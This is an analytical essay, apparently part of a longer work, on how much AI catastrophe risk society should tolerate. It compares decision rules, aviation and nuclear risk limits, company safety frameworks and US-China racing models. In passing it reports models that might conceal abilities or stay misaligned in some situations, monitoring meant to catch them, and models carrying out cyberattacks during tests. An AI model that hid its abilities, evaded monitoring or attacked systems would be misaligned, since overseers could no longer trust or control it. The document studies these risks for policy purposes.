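The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence applies a reversed burden of proof to AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports development (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel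 laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Like the 2023 sentence about extinction, the statement contains no probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign, provided they agree that developers should have to make their case first. But the statement is much more specific about policy than the 2023 sentence, because it names the activity to stop and the conditions for resuming it.

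Requiring scientific consensus before lifting the prohibition sets a standard of proof, but leaves open which scientists count and how safe "safely" is. Experts disagree so widely that a consensus may be decades away, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice. The other condition, public buy-in, requires consent, which Häggström accused Bostrom of ignoring. The public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe. For now, the demand for proof seems popular. In a poll quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64% of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

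As Bostrom describes their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Because they think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, they can usually justify the ban by comparing expected values, without appealing to precaution. That comparison might not be enough under Bostrom's life-expectancy test, which rejects an immediate launch only if the risk is above about 97%.

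Suppose researchers showed convincingly that the risk of doom was 3%. People who support a ban because they think doom is nearly certain would lose their main argument, but those who support it as a precaution could still say that developers had not yet proved the system safe.

### One case under every rule

To use invented numbers, suppose everyone accepts that an AI would carry a 5% risk of extinction if developers launched it now and a 1% risk if they waited ten years.

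In Jones's published model, the only choices are to adopt AI or do without it forever. With a gamma of 2, 10% growth and no health benefits, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%, so his planner narrowly rejects AI. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 29% and the planner adopts it.

Adding the option of a ten-year wait to Jones's formulas changes the planner's best choice from never launching to waiting when there are no health benefits. In that case, launching now is worth 324.6 years of today's consumption per person, never launching is worth 325, and waiting is worth about 333. With halved mortality, launching now is worth about 435 and waiting about 428, so the planner still narrowly prefers to launch at once.

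Bostrom's life-expectancy test favors launching now more clearly. An immediate launch gives people now alive an average of 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years, while waiting gives them about 1,088, because many would die in the meantime. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, instead of his 2.5%, waiting still gives them only about 1,290 years.

In the maxipok example, which used the same two risks, waiting was better if the background risk was below about 0.41% a year. Maxipok favors launching now if the only alternative is a world without AI, where the background risk continues forever.

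Suppose that the AI is either safe already, safe only after ten more years of work, or still deadly after ten years. Launching now could deprive people of an average of 1,099 years of life compared with waiting. Never launching could deprive them of 1,360 years, and waiting could deprive them of at most 301. Minimax regret therefore favors waiting, because its largest possible loss is the smallest of the three.

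| Rule | Launch now or never? | If a ten-year wait is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, gamma of 2, no health benefits | Never, narrowly | Wait |
| Jones, gamma of 2, mortality halved | Now | Now, narrowly |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | Now | Now |
| Maxipok, background risk of 0.1% a year | Now | Wait |
| Minimax regret, in years of life | Now | Wait |
| Maximin, if abstaining is safe | Never | Never |
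| Maximin, if a rival may launch | No answer | No answer |

If waiting is possible, the result changes in three of the seven rows and becomes less decisive in a fourth. So two people who seem to disagree about how much risk to accept may be answering different questions, one about whether to build AI at all and the other about when to build it.

Gardiner would not use maximin here, because everyone in the example trusts the probabilities. Someone who used it anyway would give the same answers if the two risks were 50% and 0.001%, as long as both counted as realistic.

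## Setting a tolerable level of risk, and who may set it

Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants set a risk threshold in advance, a stated probability and severity of harm above which they don't allow an activity, and companies have to show that each new design stays below it. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as safe enough, and they rarely express it as a probability.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

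*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' practice with that of older dangerous industries. One example is a limit the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published for airliners in 1988. Under it, any failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

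That number came from the accident record. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million flight-hours from all system faults together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the total among them.

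The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead based its limit on the risks of ordinary life. In 1986 it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so a plant could add at most 5 deaths per 10 million people a year. Deaths are hard to predict because they depend partly on the wind and the speed of an evacuation, so the commission also uses simpler benchmarks. The best known limits the chance of damage to a reactor's core to one in 10,000 per year. Most core damage would kill nobody outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor.

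Britain uses two limits instead of one. The Health and Safety Executive published the framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. An operator may run a risk between the two limits only if it has made that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year and the lower limit is one in a million. The upper limit for workers is higher, at one in 1,000, partly because the public has the risk imposed on it.

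ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An English court ruled in 1949 that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the terms of the earlier inequality, where p0 and p1 are the risks without and with the measure, L is the loss and C the cost, the operator has to adopt it whenever

k × (p0 − p1) × L > C,

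where k is a number greater than 1. Suppose that 10,000 people live near a plant, each with a one-in-20,000 yearly risk of dying in an accident there, and that a new cooling system would halve the risk for 40 years. It would save ten lives in expectation. If a life is valued at £2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £20 million. With a k of 3, the operator has to install the system if it costs less than £60 million.

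| Regulator | Event | Upper limit or benchmark | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | One type of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | no second limit |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | no second limit |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death of a given person outside the plant | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
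| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

### AI risk in the same units

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, roughly what Hubinger estimated in September 2026, is about 1.05% a year if the yearly risk is constant. Since extinction would kill everyone, this is also each person's yearly risk of dying that way. It is about 105 times the British upper limit for a member of the public and about 1,050 times the limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people. The nuclear limit is the closer comparison because regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once.

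The superforecasters of 2022, the forecasters least worried about AI, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, or about one in 20,000 a year. This is half the British upper limit for one person's risk, so the ALARP rule would apply. But it is five times the nuclear industry's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more, so a nuclear regulator would consider even this estimate too high.

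The comparison is imperfect, partly because the British limits apply to a single site while the AI estimates cover the whole industry. If five companies contributed equally to Hubinger's 1.05%, each would be responsible for about 0.2% a year, or 21 times the limit for one person's risk. Other power stations can replace a nuclear plant's electricity, but nothing may replace the cures that a superintelligence could bring, which is a reason to tolerate more risk from AI. But regulators chose the British limits for accidents that society would survive and learn from, so there is also a reason to set stricter limits for AI.

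The evidence behind the numbers also differs. Nuclear engineers work out how pumps, valves and power supplies could fail in combination, and calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of the parts. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data for a loss of control to AI. An expert's 10% is therefore a judgment rather than a calculation like the nuclear one in 10,000, and a regulator who applied the nuclear limit to AI would have to decide whose estimate to use.

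### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is one of the more exact. It is met when AI has enabled a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and has sustained that pace for several months. Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network without human help.

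Companies have a good reason to work this way, because they can test what a model can do before they release it, while nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Nuclear regulators also set a benchmark for core damage as a stand-in for deaths, but they can calculate roughly how often core damage would lead to deaths. AI companies have no similar calculation linking a model's capability to the harm it would cause.

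As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a capability shows that harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on conditions outside the model. Suppose a government will accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, twenty groups attempt such an attack each year, and a new model would give each a one-in-100,000 chance of success. The total yearly risk is one in 5,000, twice what the government accepts, so safeguards would have to halve it. If only five groups try, the risk from the same model is one in 20,000, which meets the limit without any safeguards. If laboratory equipment becomes cheap and 200 groups try, the risk rises to one in 500, even though the model's capability hasn't changed.

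Aviation regulators started with a total acceptable risk and divided it among 100 possible faults. AI companies tend to judge each type of danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies seldom explain how the risks add up. If a government accepted a total yearly risk of one in 10,000 from an industry of five companies, and each company's models posed four types of danger, an equal split would allow each company a yearly risk of only one in 200,000 for each type.

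### How evaluators scored the companies

In May 2024, AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twelve companies had done so by the time of the most detailed evaluation, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The evaluators, mostly from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion and gave lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm promises. One researcher scored most of the criteria, and others then checked the scores for consistency.

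Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, was among the weakest areas. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies said what harm they wanted to prevent. For OpenAI, severe harm meant thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's cutoff was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it set no cutoff for loss of control. No company stated what probability of such harm it would accept or described a process for choosing one. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach any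 criteria for acceptable risk to its misalignment thresholds.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A careless company could outscore a careful one that had published only a short document. The benchmark was also deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But whether any company had stated an acceptable probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

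Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't easily tell when a company has relaxed its standards. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework a month later left them out. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

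### Marginal risk and the rise of total risk

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. European transport regulators have a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones, so the principle doesn't allow risk to rise.

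AI companies' versions can let total risk rise. Suppose each company promises that a new model will add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe already posed by its rivals' models. If that risk starts at 0.1% and the companies take turns releasing models that add the full amount, it will reach 1.1% after ten releases, eleven times where it started, even though every company kept its promise. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If the companies instead measured added risk from a fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first of these models, the second release would exceed the limit.

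Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses allowing them to take competitors into account. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small".

That reasoning can be correct for one company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose two companies sell models that terrorists could use equally well, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% with both models available, 1.9% with only one and zero with neither. If one company withdraws its model, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, but if a government makes both withdraw, it falls by 2. If withdrawal is worthwhile only when it lowers the risk by at least 0.5 points, the company should keep selling and the government should stop both. So marginal risk is the right measure for a company that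 can't influence its rivals, but a poor basis for deciding how much risk the whole industry may create.

### Two routes to "low" risk

Two parties may agree on a level of risk but disagree about the reasons for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company had raised one of its ratings from "very low" because of recent incidents, including cyberattacks that its models carried out during tests.

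Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of its behavior. If a model was misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

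The difference matters because the next model will be more capable. The numbers in the calculation below are invented, and neither party published a calculation like it. A catastrophe happens only if the model is misaligned, the model is capable of causing one, and the safeguards fail.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the chance of being capable rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
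| Relies on alignment and safeguards | 5% | 10% | 40% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Relies on limited capability | 25% | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 16% |

The risk today is the same in both rows, so both evaluators would approve the current model. Only the evaluator in the first row has much reason to expect the next one to be fairly safe too. A shared verdict of "low" is therefore much weaker agreement than it appears, and the evaluators could disagree by the next release.

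METR's other reviews show the same pattern. In a review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody can have before a release. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold meant to indicate it.

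"Low" is also too vague to set a limit. A yearly risk of one in 1,000 may seem low to a software company, but it is ten times the British upper limit for a member of the public.

### Who experts think should decide

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts who should set such limits and how (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network of AI policy experts linked to the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries. The 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements. A separate public consultation let other people add views that the experts might have missed. The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the results.

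The participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several groups involved, and thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Most thought a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly. They also worried that companies would underestimate their own risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

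The participants agreed on who should be involved in the decision, but not on how to justify a particular threshold. The options included cost-benefit analysis, limits from other industries, expert opinion and public preferences. These can lead to very different thresholds. In Jones's economic model, a one-time extinction risk of several percent is sometimes acceptable, while the nuclear limits would rule out anything close to that.

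The survey probably overstates support for the idea of thresholds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned the idea anyway.

### What the public would accept

Opinion polls are only a rough guide to how much AI risk people would tolerate, because pollsters usually ask what should be legal rather than what probability of disaster is acceptable. "Proven safe" has no agreed meaning, so the 64% who wanted superhuman AI to be proven safe first could include both people who would accept a one-in-a-million risk and people who would accept one in 100. The survey of American national security practitioners came closer to measuring tolerance, because it compared their estimate of the risk with the limit they would set, but its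 111 respondents were specialists and don't represent the public.

Older research on other dangers gives some idea of what a better poll might find. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. His method assumed that people had accepted whatever risks they were living with.

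In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly about the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought most of them should be safer, so people can tolerate a risk without approving of it. They were also stricter about dangers they dreaded or that could kill many people at once. The sample was small and came from an Oregon civic group and its members' spouses, but many later studies have also found that people are stricter about risks they dread. Extinction from AI would be involuntary, dreaded and as deadly as a danger can be, so most people would probably want a much lower limit on its risk than they accept for cars or medicines.

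People also find it hard to give meaningful answers about tiny probabilities. Answers to a poll on acceptable risk could depend on the question's format as much as the extinction estimates did in the experiment run by the organizers of the 2022 tournament.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks suggests an objection that applies whatever the level of risk. If a man points a revolver with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. On this view, a company that takes a 1% chance of killing everyone wrongs eight billion people who never agreed to it, even if nobody dies. The company couldn't compensate them if they did die, and they can't move away from the danger as they could from a nuclear plant.

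A strict right not to have risks imposed on you would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and every airliner endangers the people underneath it. Hansson, the philosopher who defended maximin as a rule for precaution, proposed a weaker right, under which people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic because they also benefit from the roads, for example when they need an ambulance.

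Whether AI meets Hansson's condition depends on who gets the benefits. If superintelligence cures diseases everywhere, a farmer in Bolivia might gain as much as a shareholder in California. But if most of the gains go to shareholders, the farmer bears the same risk of death for much less benefit and cannot impose a similar risk in return.

The usual reply is that delay also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them might live if advanced AI arrived sooner. If everyone had a veto, some people would veto building AI and others would veto waiting, so no policy could win unanimous consent.

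The reply shows that unanimity is impossible, but it doesn't make the two risks morally equal. A delay leaves the patient with a disease she already had, while a launch exposes healthy people to a new danger. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Supporters of faster development can answer that a ban does more than fail to help, because it stops people from building something that might save the patient. But a patient who takes an experimental drug usually risks only her own life, while a launch also puts other people at risk.

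Häggström wants a majority vote, which is a practical substitute for unanimity but can still put many people at risk without their consent. If 60% of humanity accepted a 2% risk of extinction, the other 3.2 billion people would face it too, and 64 million of them would die in expectation. If the majority instead chose a two-year delay, about 62 million people would die who might have lived, on the very generous assumption that AI could have prevented half of all deaths from the start. The losers in most democratic decisions can campaign to reverse the result at the next election, which they couldn't do after an extinction.

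Consent may therefore be more useful as a requirement for how the risk limit is set than as a veto. It doesn't determine whether the limit should be one in 100 or one in a million, but it is a strong reason against letting those who would profit choose the limit for everyone else.

### Companies that set their own limits

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan for slowing AI down. Karpf likes parts of the plan and believes Amodei is sincere. But he argues that all of the plan's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that Anthropic can revise them when they become inconvenient.

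Karpf is especially skeptical of "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside an AI company with the same access as its employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government puts them there and can impose large fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of the staff's pay will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement resembles the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

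Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The company said that evaluators should not own shares in the firms they evaluate. It also argued that some safety-relevant information can't be published because it could help criminals or competitors, so the public needs someone trustworthy who can see it.

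METR's record so far is better than Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen suggests. METR wrote its October review of the risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change, and the published text was openly critical. The weakness Karpf identifies is that METR can call a risk report inadequate but can't stop a model from being used or make Anthropic collect better evidence.

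Aviation also shows that government control of the limit isn't enough on its own. The FAA sets the one-in-a-billion figure, but it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing rated a failure of the plane's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit never applied to it. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

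Ziosi and colleagues list several proposals to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Regulators could choose the evaluators from an approved list and rotate them, public or pooled funds could pay for the work, and evaluators could have a legal right to publish critical findings. These measures would address Karpf's worries about pay and capture, but not his demand for enforcement. Qualified evaluators would also be hard to find, because only a few organizations have the expertise and computing power to evaluate the most advanced models.

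## How national rivalry changes the risk a government accepts

A government could limit the risk that every AI company in its own country takes, but it could not impose that limit on companies abroad. If the United States slowed its companies down, Chinese companies could continue, and their systems might cause the same catastrophe. China might also pull ahead and use its AI to dominate other countries. A government can therefore refuse to slow down even if it wants humanity to survive and believes that AI threatens human survival.

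### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race could push competitors to give up safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

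A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the others. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams keep adjusting their precautions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

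Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when

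s = µ / (e × n),

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the fewest precautions, because they would hardly ever win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions enough to take the lead, because it would rather accept the extra danger than lose.

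The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, the value at which the largest possible difference in skill matters as much as dropping all precautions. The figures follow from the formulas and are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
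| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. Adding teams lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that neglected safety. For example, when µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

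The race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that might already be winning has less reason to cut its precautions. But governments that know nothing about each other's AI can't check whether their rivals have slowed down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The United States and China know a fair amount about each other's models, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. In that case, halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead does. A policy that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave the leader's safety at 0.4. The second team's enmity sets this limit, because that team decides whether overtaking is worth the danger. If the model is right, how careful American companies can be depends partly on how much China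 fears an American victory.

In the model, the winner takes everything and precautions always slow a team down. Real competition is less extreme, because a country that comes second may still be able to defend itself, and some customers may prefer a developer with a good safety record.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium. As an invented example, suppose two countries are racing, with a 10% risk of extinction. If only one slows down, the risk falls to 9%, but its rival's chance of winning and dominating the world rises by 30 percentage points. If both slow down, the risk falls to 5% and neither country's chance of winning changes.

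Let extinction count as a loss of 1 and the rival's dominance as a loss of r. Leaving aside any benefits lost through delay, slowing alone is worthwhile when

0.01 × 1 > 0.30 × r, or r < 1/30.

A government that considers extinction 20 times as bad as its rival's dominance should therefore still refuse to slow down alone. If both countries slow down, the risk of extinction falls by 5 percentage points without giving the rival an advantage, so slowing together is worthwhile however bad the government considers the rival's dominance.

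Either country might still break an agreement to slow down together. Suppose their positions are symmetric. If one races while the other slows, the racing country faces a 9% risk of extinction, and its rival's chance of winning falls by 30 points. Compared with both racing, the racing country gains 0.01 + 0.30r, whereas it would gain 0.05 if both slowed. It therefore does better by cheating when r is above about 13%.

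| Rival's dominance compared with extinction | Best choice if the rival races | Best choice if the rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.3% as bad | Slow | Slow |
| 3.3% to 13.3% as bad | Race | Slow |
| More than 13.3% as bad | Race | Race |

Governments in the middle row only need to be confident that the other side will slow down too. Governments in the bottom row also need a way to punish cheating, even though both sides would be better off slowing down together than racing.

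The agreement doesn't have to be cheat-proof to be worth signing. Suppose there is a probability q that the rival secretly keeps racing and nobody finds out. Signing is better than continuing to race when

0.05 − 0.04q > 0.30 × q × r.

With a 50% chance of cheating, a government should sign if it considers the rival's dominance less than a fifth as bad as extinction. If the chance is below about 15%, it should sign even if it considers the two equally bad.

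### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps for slowing AI development without letting China win. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, the arrangement Karpf criticized. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult, so he wants governments to support it. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", given how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in order, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead.

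Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", a view he also attributes to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. To protect the democracies' lead, he wants Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

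Amodei's limit is the same as the racing model's result when enmity is 1. The leader then takes precautions that use up exactly its lead, so the rival can't overtake it even by dropping all of its own precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could take twice as many precautions.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fuller argument for staying ahead of China. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers), and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States does neither, China catches up or pulls ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models to automate repression.

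According to Anthropic, American models were at least several months ahead that spring, and prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead of several months is too short for the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for. His support for chip controls is therefore consistent with his support for slowing down, because a longer lead would let American companies spend longer on safety. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is well within even the shorter lead.

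Anthropic also argues that a close race would make it harder to work on safety in both countries. Companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In the racing model, too, a small lead means few precautions. But the model doesn't show that a lead over China would be enough by itself, because leading American companies also compete with one another. A company that is two years ahead of China and two weeks ahead of its nearest American rival is still under pressure to hurry. Amodei's second step is meant to address that pressure.

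### What the two governments have said

American officials have mostly talked about winning the AI race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July, the White House called its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump brought technology leaders to the White House to endorse a voluntary accord. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

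Trump's position on China is less clear. In late September, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

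Fear of China may not be Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is near zero has no reason to slow down because of it, whether or not there is a rival. His refusal is therefore poor evidence that a government that takes the danger seriously would put rivalry ahead of survival.

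China's government speaks more openly about losing control of AI but has not offered to slow down either. At the September summit, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control. Earlier that month, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and wants stronger safeguards to keep the technology from getting out of control (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). "Equal emphasis" does not specify which would take priority if development and security conflicted.

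The commerce ministry more bluntly called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei asks for restrictions that would slow China down while accepting that pacing will eventually require its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in those restrictions because it competes with Chinese models.

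Xiang's complaint has some merit. In the hypothetical case, a joint slowdown is worthwhile for both countries because it doesn't change who wins. Suppose the deal came with chip controls that lowered China's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and raised America's by the same amount. China should then accept only if it considers American dominance less than half as bad as extinction. If the controls shifted the odds by 30 points, China would have to consider American dominance less than a sixth as bad.

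In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) likewise think that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat can work if it makes continued racing less attractive to China than an agreement. It could also raise enmity by confirming Chinese fears about what an American victory would mean. In November, Amodei was still recommending coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

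### Disputes that evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about how much slowing alone would help a rival. The invented case assumes that it would raise the rival's chance of dominance by 30 percentage points, but a country with an 18-month lead might be able to slow by six months and raise that chance by only 3 points. Slowing alone would then be worthwhile for anyone who considers the rival's dominance less than a third as bad as extinction.

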